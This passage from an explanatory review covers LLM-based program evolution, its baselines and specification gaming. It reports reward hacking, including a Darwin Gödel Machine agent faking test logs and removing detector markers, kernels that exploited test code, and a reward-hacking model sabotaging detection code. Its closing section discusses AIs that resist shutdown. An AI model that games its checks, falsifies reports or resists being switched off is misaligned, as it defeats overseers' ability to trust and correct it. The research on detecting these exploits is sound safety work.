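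Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23% to 28%.

Matching the methods by tokens instead of proposals changed the result less than a sixfold difference in token use would suggest. With equal numbers of proposals, evolution's lead was already 5% or less in 11 pairs. Matching by tokens gave sampling more attempts, but they helped little because its scores had levelled off. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the best score by less than 0.5% on three of the tasks, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6% on Cloudcast.

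The comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when the independent programs ran out, so it covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving at that point, so Oved and colleagues say the comparison favours sampling and evolution's true leads may be larger. But they chose the best number of runs after seeing the results, which favours evolution, because a user would have to guess that number.

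A small percentage difference can also matter a lot. In circle packing, the leading systems' best results differ by less than 0.01%, so a method that trails by 4% is far from the record.

Oved and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between the tasks. The Heilbronn problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps making it better, while on the other four tasks a fresh program is almost as good and far cheaper. Runs with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 support this explanation, with evolution leading by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and by 1% to 7% on circle packing.

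Results with a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, fit this pattern less well. On the three remaining tasks, evolution led by 6% to 59% at equal tokens. Its lead was at least 53% on Cloudcast, where it had barely led with GPT-5 mini. Across all three models, the lead was 5% or less in only 13 of 30 pairs. How much evolution adds therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and the headline result holds mainly for GPT-5 mini.

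### More runs or longer runs

A budget of 800 proposals can be split into 4 runs of 200 rounds or 40 runs of 20. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved and colleagues, September 2026) found no split that works best in general. On PRISM, with about that budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. With ten times the budget, EvoX reached its best expected score there with 32 runs of 60 rounds, which used less than a quarter of the available proposals.

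The number of runs can also change which system looks best. Papers usually report one to three runs. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve beat EvoX by 0.0304 to 0.0296 when each had one run, but EvoX was slightly ahead, by 0.0352 to 0.0350, when each had forty. A single run shows a system's typical result, while the best of forty depends on its rare successes, so a system with a lower average can come out ahead if its results vary more.

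The reversal was larger on Cloudcast, where EvoX ranked last at one run and first at forty. That result is less trustworthy, though, because the October study found that a leading EvoX program on that task had misreported its costs.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared several evolutionary systems with independent sampling and with a method they call sequential conditioned sampling:

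1. Ask the model for a batch of programs.
2. Discard the programs that fail to run.
3. Show the model a random selection of the rest, whatever their scores, and ask for a new batch.
4. Repeat for a few generations, optionally start again from nothing, and return the best program found.

In this method, new programs can inherit from old ones, but a high score doesn't make a program more likely to be passed on. The method therefore tests whether selection during the search adds anything to inheritance.

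They tested each method on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, with $20 worth of calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The evolutionary system was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. A budget in dollars includes the cost of evolution's longer prompts, so this comparison avoids the main fault that Oved and colleagues found. But ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of the differences could be luck.

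On the problem of fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both baselines reached 438, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what simple search could achieve on the hardest problems.

The value of building on earlier programs varied in other fields. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems when each method could write 50 programs. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such contests, six times. Independent sampling did so only twice.

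Changing the problem could help more than changing the search. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all their methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Prompts also affected the results, with ShinkaEvolve finding its published circle packing in all three runs when the prompt contained an expert's hints and in one of three without them. A new system can therefore appear better than an old one just because its developers wrote a more helpful prompt.

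When the candidates were agents for answering competition mathematics questions, noisy scores led every automated search to choose an agent whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. Asking the model five or ten times and taking the most common answer lost only about five points and was more accurate on the new questions than the chosen agents. With about 100 test questions per agent, the top score among dozens of agents depends heavily on luck. Re-testing the most promising agents on more questions reduced the problem.

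Some developers of evolutionary systems have contributed to this criticism. Sebastian Risi works at Sakana AI, and Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped run ShinkaEvolve for the comparison. Gideoni and colleagues also cite later work on mathematical proofs by George Tsoukalas and others, including several of AlphaEvolve's creators. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that a very simple evolutionary pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

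### Always editing the best program

The simplest evolutionary alternative to independent sampling is to always edit the best program found so far. This resembles the (1+1) algorithm, but it produces many offspring per round and uses a language model instead of random bit flips.

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested this method, which they call Hill Sampling, with up to 512 edits per round. As a control, they requested the same total number of edits but always to the original program. Both methods put one program in the prompt, so an attempt should take about the same compute with either, unless the programs grow. Hill Sampling clearly did better on circle packing. It also did best on a problem about overlapping functions posed by Paul Erdős, though the control had a high average. The two performed about equally on a problem about sums and differences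 of whole numbers. Each result is based on three runs, and the researchers used a different model for each problem.

Hill Sampling's best circle packing had a total radius of 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. Hill Sampling took 14 rounds, or 7,168 programs, and less than five hours on eight GPUs. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tested common additions one at a time, including separate subpopulations, a rule favouring dissimilar programs, and feedback from running the code. None improved the results significantly, and most made them worse. Hill Sampling also did much worse without a starting program.

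Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of such extras in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. (A harness is the software around the model that controls which programs it is shown and which it edits.) Their baseline also edits only the best program so far. They added features to it in two directions, towards OpenEvolve and towards a tree-search system, and tested 30 versions on 12 combinations of four models and three mathematical problems. The models made more than 3.1 million proposals in total.

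No version was reliably better than the baseline. The strongest picked a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best program otherwise. It beat the baseline on at least 7 of the 12 combinations in 91% of simulated comparisons. A result that strong would have had about a 2% probability of arising by chance if this had been the only version tested, but correcting for the 30 versions tested raised the probability to 68%. The complete OpenEvolve design won a majority of the combinations in only 3% of the comparisons. Gupta and colleagues counted proposals, not tokens, so their results don't account for OpenEvolve's longer prompts. Counting tokens would probably make it look worse.

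Selection did help when it was applied to whole searches. Twelve different versions started at once, and only the best five continued after a quarter of a run, the best two after half and the best one after three quarters. In total, this amounts to five complete runs. The method reached an average score of 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline and 82.49% for five runs of a randomly chosen version.

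The simple method that does so well in both of these studies has inheritance and selection, so the results are evidence against the more complicated ways of choosing parents rather than against evolution as a whole. They are compatible with the proofs that islands and varied populations can save a search from a dead end, because those proofs concern landscapes on which random mutation gets stuck. A language model can often rewrite a program completely in one step, which may leave fewer dead ends to escape.

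### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

When the candidate is a network's weights, the main alternative to evolution is reinforcement learning. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI reported that evolution strategies performed about as well as reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks and video games, but needed more trials. They used populations of 10,000 on networks with at most a few million weights. Most researchers assumed the method could not work on language models with billions of weights.

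Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it with a population of only 30. Each round goes as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a different set of small random changes, εₙ, to the weights of each.
2. Have every copy answer the training questions, and score the answers.
3. Rescale the 30 scores so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, giving Zₙ.
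4. Update the original weights by θ ← θ + α × (1/30) × Σ Zₙεₙ.

No copy survives. The update moves the weights towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution was compared with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and the newer GRPO, at an equal number of training evaluations. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved for five of the seven models, with the better of two settings for GRPO.

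| Model and number of weights | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings for all the evolution runs, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

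A later test did not reproduce the large lead. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO, on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Evolution strategies came within three or four percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it overall. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 77.4% with evolution and 80.4% with GRPO. The paper suggests that the two tests may differ because of the GRPO software, the settings or the way results were measured. Part of the original lead may therefore be due to a weak implementation of GRPO.

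The two groups also disagree about side effects. When Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model to give shorter answers, evolution changed its behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward, which they took to mean that the model had kept its earlier abilities. The later paper found that evolution caused marked forgetting. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that the later paper attributed this to updates that were larger and spread over more of the weights than GRPO's. Both findings may be correct, since the models and tasks differed, but testing earlier abilities gives more direct evidence of forgetting than measuring how much behaviour changed.

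A rough calculation shows why the updates are so large. If the reward changes smoothly, an update from N random directions in a model with d weights has a useful part and a random part about √(d/N) times as long. With 3 billion weights and 30 random directions, the random part is 10,000 times as long. Training can still work if the reward depends on only a few directions, because most of the random movement then doesn't affect the task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* cites evidence that fine-tuning has this property. But that movement may still damage other abilities, which would be consistent with the forgetting.

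Small populations may work only because the model has already learned so much. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch required large populations.

Beck and colleagues used evolution strategies to train models of 20 billion weights or more during a search for programs. On circle packing, the training improved the average program but made the best one worse. Randomly changing the weights without ever updating the model produced a better best program, and ordinary sampling from the unchanged model did better still. The update is designed to raise the average score, which a model can achieve by writing safer, more similar programs. Beck and colleagues tried to correct this by scoring each changed copy of the model by the best of eight programs, but the method was still not competitive with Hill Sampling.

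## Unintended results of selection

Selection keeps and copies whatever scores well, even when a flaw in the fitness function lets a candidate score well without doing the job. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the measure is a reward or an evaluator's score. People who evolve programs have shared anecdotes about it for decades, and in 2026 a team at IBM published counts of how often it happens in language-model evolution.

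### How a rare loophole takes over

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring. Someone who checks 100 candidates by hand has a 1% chance of meeting one. A search through 8,000 candidates, the number that Oved and colleagues allowed each system on each task, contains at least one exploit with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

With 80,000 candidates, the probability is 99.97%.

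This calculation treats the candidates as independent, which suits a search that writes every program from scratch. Such a search would produce 0.8 exploits on average. In an evolutionary search, the exploit has to arise by chance only once. If a program with the exploit outscores the candidates that do the task as intended, it becomes a parent and its offspring inherit the exploit. The exploit can spread through the population quickly, so if it appears early, thousands of programs can have inherited it by the end of the search.

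Exploits also tend to outscore legitimate solutions by a wide margin. Real improvements get harder to find as a search goes on, while a flawed score may have no upper limit. Some flaws reward even partial exploits. If a program can finish sooner by skipping work, it gains a little from skipping one item and more from skipping ten. Selection can then build the full exploit in small steps, even if no single mutation would have produced it.

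Designers miss these flaws because they know what they meant the score to measure. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns fitness for each mess it clears up, and can earn more by making new messes. He distinguishes this from a negative side effect, such as when a robot reaches its destination but breaks a vase on the way, because the score there describes the goal correctly but leaves out the damage.

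### Deleted files and organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. Its fitness function counts the tests a program passes. In one experiment, the tests compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the stored files when it ran, and with the files missing, it and all the others passed. In another experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked only that the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. When researchers limited how much processor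 time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

Charles Ofria, a developer of Avida, wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they appeared dead in the test but copied quickly elsewhere.

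Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This slowed the rise but did not stop it, because organisms evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could speed up afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent during the run and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

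Ofria's filter deleted the mutants that copied fast under test conditions, so the fast copiers that remained were those that did not copy fast during the test. An organism does not need to understand that it is in a test for this to happen.

Simulated bodies produce similar results. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some also somersaulted to travel farther. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

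Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping and scored creatures by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that never moved. He changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, and some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them move, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each was a heavy head on a long pole, and as it toppled head first, its foot swung high into the air.

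Faults in a simulator can produce the same effect as faults in a score. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a ship, with penalties for heavy forces on the plane and pilot. He expected a long search, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded these violent landings as gentle.

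Fixing one flaw often exposes another, as it did for Ofria and Krcah. Lehman describes repeated patching as researchers' usual response. Sometimes they give up before they have fixed every flaw. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm placed every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next run produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

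#### Bloat

A correct fitness function would not prevent every unintended result, because selection also favours candidates that pass on their working code undamaged. In early genetic programming, evolved programs kept growing until the search became very slow. Most of the added code did nothing except protect the working code from random changes. If 90% of a program is junk, a random change to one part leaves the working code alone nine times out of ten. Programs with more junk therefore had more undamaged offspring, although they were no better at the task. The junk also made useful changes rarer. Wilke's slow but robust programs in Avida won at high mutation rates for a related reason.

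### Surprises that were useful

The process that finds loopholes also finds good designs that nobody had considered, and the two can look alike at first. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for picking out one of several input signals, and one solution seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected a fault in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible case, and it was correct every time. The solution relied on the order in which the software applied the rules, so it needed fewer of them.

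Another example comes from the six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues taught to walk after damage. One cell of their grid was for gaits in which no foot touches the ground, and they expected it to stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Some solutions work but depend on conditions the designer never intended. Lehman and colleagues recount second-hand an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a chip that software can rewire. The task was to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations a circuit did it perfectly. But it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off parts that had no connection to the main circuit, its performance fell, so those parts were apparently influencing it through weak electromagnetic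 effects.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. One of their circuits produced the required signal without oscillating, by acting as a radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

Thompson's circuit met its stated goal, but whether it is a success depends on its use. It would be enough for someone who needed it to work only on one chip in one laboratory, but a manufacturer would need a fitness function that tested each design on many chips at many temperatures.

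Exploits can also be useful because they reveal bugs that people have missed. The creatures and controllers that exploited physical simulators showed developers where the simulators were wrong. Feldt later proposed deliberately using evolution to find faults in software, and his work became an early part of the field of search-based software engineering.

### What anecdotes leave out

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 accounts from 90 submissions to a call for surprising stories. Nobody recorded how many experiments produced nothing odd. The collection therefore shows that exploits take many forms and that experienced researchers fail to foresee them, but it can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur.

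A call for striking stories exaggerates the problem of exploits. But the scientific literature understates it because, as Lehman points out, researchers usually treat an exploit as their own mistake, correct the fitness function and publish only the version that worked. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. They suggest surveying researchers to measure how often surprises occur, though a survey would still rely on what people remember and choose to report.

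### Counting exploits in language-model evolution

The two studies by Oved and colleagues come closer to a rate, because they kept complete logs of every run.

The clearest exploit was in transaction scheduling. A program receives three workloads of 100 database transactions and has to order each one so that everything finishes as early as possible. The score is

1,000,000 / (1 + total finishing time).

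A checker then confirms that the schedule is valid. Oved and colleagues found that it tests only whether the schedule is a proper ordering of the transactions it contains, not whether any are missing, so a schedule with a single transaction passes.

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and dropped the other 297. Its finishing time was 46, which gave it an official score of 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third, for a finishing time of about 200 and a score of 4,973. EvoX's best program was the only one to schedule every transaction, and it ranked last, with a finishing time of 227 and a score of 4,386.

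Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the extreme exploit. At that rate, the chance of seeing it is 5% in a single run and about 15% in three runs. Although rare, the exploit distorts the averages. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run and EvoX 4,255, but if both exploiting runs scored 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900, which is less than EvoX's average.

In their October study, Oved and colleagues checked the best programs from all five tasks, mostly by rerunning them. The table shows in how many runs the best program exploited the scorer, and how removing those programs changed evolution's score relative to independent sampling.

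| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs with such a winner | Effect of removing them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with transactions missing | 3 of 120 | Largest lead falls from 5.06 times to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that deliver no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | Plans that understate their own cost | 2 of 113 | One lead falls from 1.08 times to 1.05 |
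| PRISM | A service that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, as an existing check had excluded them |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

About 5% of the winners in the runs the team could check were exploits, but the rate ranged from zero to 18% across tasks. Five tasks are too few to give a typical rate, and researchers often choose tasks for which a scorer already exists. The model mattered as well. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the changes, all 118 transaction-scheduling winners that the team checked placed every transaction, even though the runs used the same faulty checker.

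The logs also show selection spreading an exploit. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. From then on, a better schedule could hardly raise the top score, so the search used much of its remaining budget on variations of a program that skipped the work.

AdaEvolve's 5.06-fold lead also implies that none of the programs the same model wrote independently used the extreme exploit, although the same checker would have accepted it. This is only weak evidence that repeated selection finds loopholes that sampling misses, because AdaEvolve's runs found the exploit just twice in 8,000 proposals, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance.

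The task came from the group of Cheng, Liu and colleagues, whose *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) argues that evolution suits research on computer system performance because solutions are unusually easy to verify. It is simple to check, for example, that a load balancer schedules every task it receives. However, the transaction checker in the group's benchmark did not test whether every transaction was scheduled. The flaw was easy to miss because the group made only 18 runs on the task, and these show no sign of the extreme exploit. The reported averages, each over three runs, were all between about 3,600 and 4,250, and a single score of 21,277 would have pushed an average above 7,000.

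#### A score with the wrong weights

A scorer can work exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) evolved algorithms that use the present distribution of matter to reconstruct its distribution in the early universe. It first scored each algorithm by how well its reconstruction correlated with the true distribution, averaged equally over all length scales. The search produced algorithms that gave up a lot of accuracy at large scales for slight gains at small ones.

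An equally weighted average allows this if most of the scales in it are small. Suppose 90% are small. Gaining 0.02 on each small scale adds 0.018 to the average, while losing 0.15 on each of the rest subtracts only 0.015. But the signal cosmologists want from these reconstructions is mainly at large scales, so Li and colleagues judged the high-scoring algorithms scientifically useless. They added penalties for falling below a minimum correlation at large scales, which they say effectively eliminated the problem. They don't report how many candidates had exploited the first score.

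#### Systems that defeated their own tests

In two exploits from 2025, agents tampered with the evidence used to evaluate them. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a fake log of its code passing tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues then tried to evolve agents that didn't do this, scoring them with a detector that looked for special markers in the record of each genuine tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to.

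In the same year, Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system that wrote faster versions of CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed speed increases of 10 to 100 times. After outside programmers failed to reproduce some of them, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a way to reuse memory in the testing code, so that some kernels passed the check without doing the calculation correctly. The programmers found the problem quickly because Sakana had published the kernels.

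### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Models trained by reinforcement learning also exploit flawed scores. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, showed a language model documents describing how to use known loopholes in real programming tasks, then trained it on those tasks. The model learned tricks such as ending a program early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

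METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered the problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. These estimates differ by a factor of about 24, compared with a factor of five for AdaEvolve's exploit.

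These results show that reward hacking is not unique to evolution, but they cannot show which method leads to it more often. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give both methods the same flawed scorer, model and amount of computing, then count the exploits. In 2019, Lehman left open whether evolution has different safety problems from other machine learning, and the question is still hard to answer from separate experiments on different tasks.

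Researchers at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to play the Atari game Q*bert, part of a standard set of tests for reinforcement learning. Their system found a sequence of moves that left the game stuck at the end of the first level while the points kept rising. This raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The developers of another version of the game had not known about the bug either. This single case doesn't establish a general tendency.

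The way the methods work suggests that they could fail differently. An evolutionary algorithm usually delivers its single best candidate, so one exploit in thousands of attempts can become the final product. Reinforcement learning changes a model's general habits, so an exploit has to bring in reward often enough for training to reinforce it. Evolved programs also run as code, sometimes with access to the files that determine their scores, as GenProg's did. (A model trained by reinforcement learning has the same opportunity if it can run code.)

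A learned exploit may do more harm in reinforcement learning than in language-model evolution, where the weights usually stay fixed. In that case the exploit exists only in the archive, and deleting the programs that contain it removes it. In Anthropic's experiment, the model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. The researchers had chosen tasks with many loopholes and told the model about them, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary training. But the experiment shows that when training changes the weights, learning an exploit can affect a model's behavior beyond the task. Evolution strategies applied to a model's weights could have the same effect.

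### Safeguards and their evidence

A common precaution is to test the final program on cases the search never used. For a task about renting cheap but unreliable cloud computers, Cheng and colleagues used 30% of the usage records in the search and reported results on the full set. This helps to expose a program that suits only the records used in the search, although the full set presumably still included those records. Testing on new cases does not help when the scorer is flawed. AdaEvolve's program would score just as well on any new workload, because the checker would still not detect the missing transactions.

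Catching that kind of exploit requires a second check that measures something the first one left out. Oved and colleagues ran the winning transaction schedulers again and counted how many transactions each one placed. They went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if its score would beat the best one that had already passed, which cut the number of re-runs from 200 to about six per run.

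In Cloudcast, the task is to plan cheap transfers of data between cloud regions. The scorer took its prices from the plan itself, so a program could list false prices to get a low cost. Re-running the program gave the same low cost, so Oved and colleagues found these programs only by comparing the plan with the real network. Seven of the 120 Cloudcast winners could not be re-run.

An audit after the search also cannot recover the wasted effort. In three transaction-scheduling runs, all the top candidates in the archive used the exploit, and Oved and colleagues had to drop those runs from the comparison. They recommend recording how much of the work each candidate completes while the search is running. ShinkaEvolve goes further by allowing only programs that pass a correctness test to become parents, so an exploit that the test detects cannot spread. According to Cheng and colleagues, OpenEvolve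 does not have this restriction.

The two tasks whose scorers fully checked the output had no exploits in 240 runs, which would have been unlikely if the true exploit rate were above about 1.25%. But both are geometry problems, in which a few lines of code can confirm that circles don't overlap or that points lie inside a triangle. The results show that thorough checking works where it is easy, but they are weaker evidence about tasks such as managing a data centre, where nobody can list every way to fail.

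Adding a new test to the score has had mixed results. Li and colleagues' penalties worked, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector and Ofria's first two filters led to candidates that passed the test and kept the unwanted behaviour. The difference may lie in what each test measured. The penalties measured large-scale accuracy, which was what the researchers wanted. The detector looked for markers that an agent could remove, and Ofria's first two filters measured copying speed in an artificial setting. His final version, which measured speed in the environment where the organisms lived, succeeded. When a direct measurement isn't possible, a check kept out of the selection process stays useful because the search can't adapt to it.

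Lehman suggests having people judge candidates during the search. A person would have spotted Krcah's toppling creatures at a glance, but judging every candidate is a lot of work. At one minute each, 8,000 candidates would take 133 hours, and Lehman notes that people tire of the task. A model trained to imitate their judgment can take over, but then the search may find flaws in the model. Looking only at candidates that set a new record is more practical. If 40 runs each produce about six such candidates, as in the audit by Oved and colleagues, one person could view them all in four hours.

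Some designers hope that making small edits instead of complete rewrites will keep a search safer. Lehman suggests that a slightly altered copy of a safe robot controller is more likely to be safe than a heavily altered one, but he was writing about accidents during learning and offered this as an assumption for researchers to develop. Small edits also make it easier for a person to see what has changed.

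There is little evidence that small edits prevent reward hacking. MadEvolve makes about 70% of its changes as small patches by default, but it still produced useless candidates with high scores. A small edit can have a large effect. For example, one added line can make a scheduler drop most of its transactions. If partly exploiting a flaw already raises the score, as with the transaction checker, a search can also reach the full exploit through a series of edits that each look harmless.

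## Whether humans can keep control of evolving AI

In nearly every evolving AI system built so far, people choose how candidates are scored, own the computers and can end the run. A candidate may exploit a flawed evaluator, but the search software still controls where it is copied. Since 2023, a few philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether people will keep this control. They all think AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves freely and competed for resources. They disagree about whether competition between companies already pushes AI in that direction, and about how close developers are to losing control of copying.

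### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies will expose AI systems to natural selection, and that the systems that spread best will tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities. Developers base new versions on old ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier architectures and data. Some versions win more users than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology as its rival, Chrome.

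He also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its usual form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where z is a variant's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers any change in the trait between a variant and its copies.

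The equation applies to AI systems, but it doesn't determine which traits they will evolve. Suppose half of all agents never break the law and the other half try only to avoid getting caught. Hendrycks expects the second kind to do better, because they can break the law when it helps them and obey it when it doesn't. If they spread 10% faster than the first kind, their share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If customers and courts punish them enough to make them spread 10% more slowly, it falls to 47.4%. Both outcomes are natural selection by Lewontin's definition, so Hendrycks's argument depends on what the market and the law reward.

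By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. Cuckoos are selfish in this sense, and a program that puts someone out of work often is too. This is far from seeking power, but Hendrycks supposes that competition could lead from one to the other. Companies will give agents vaguer goals and more freedom, including bank accounts and authority over other agents, because companies that keep checking every decision will fall behind. Agents that gain influence or avoid being switched off would then achieve more and be harder to remove. He presents this scenario as speculative, and adds that it could happen fast, since several generations of AI might fit into a few minutes, and that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

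### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them slightly. AI companies, by contrast, copy ideas from all their competitors and sometimes redesign a whole system at once. The respect that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is whether someone with foresight does the selecting.

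They compare AI with domestic animals. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs qualify fully, and owners have bred many kinds to be meek and obedient, often killing those that attacked people. Dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced the opposite of selfishness. By the same test, AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild.

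Boudry and Friederich point out that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The argument therefore rules out only selfishness that arises because nobody is doing the selecting, not harmful traits that a buyer wants or doesn't notice.

Nobody controls a whole market, so competition might still produce systems that no single company would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished failures. For example, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed lapses in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because engineers can't list the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as they can for a reactor, and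 don't fully understand how such systems work.

The aviation example is less reassuring than it looks because customers can select only for qualities they can observe. Plane crashes are obvious, but Hendrycks notes that an AI system can also spread by merely appearing useful.

An AI system might also hide selfish aims from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to want to hide its aims. That is a fair reply to the claim that evolution creates the selfishness, but it does not cover selfish aims from other sources, such as the mismatched goals that Hubinger and colleagues think ordinary training can produce. Boudry and Friederich say they are not ruling those out.

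They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money over many generations, selection would probably favour those that resist being switched off.

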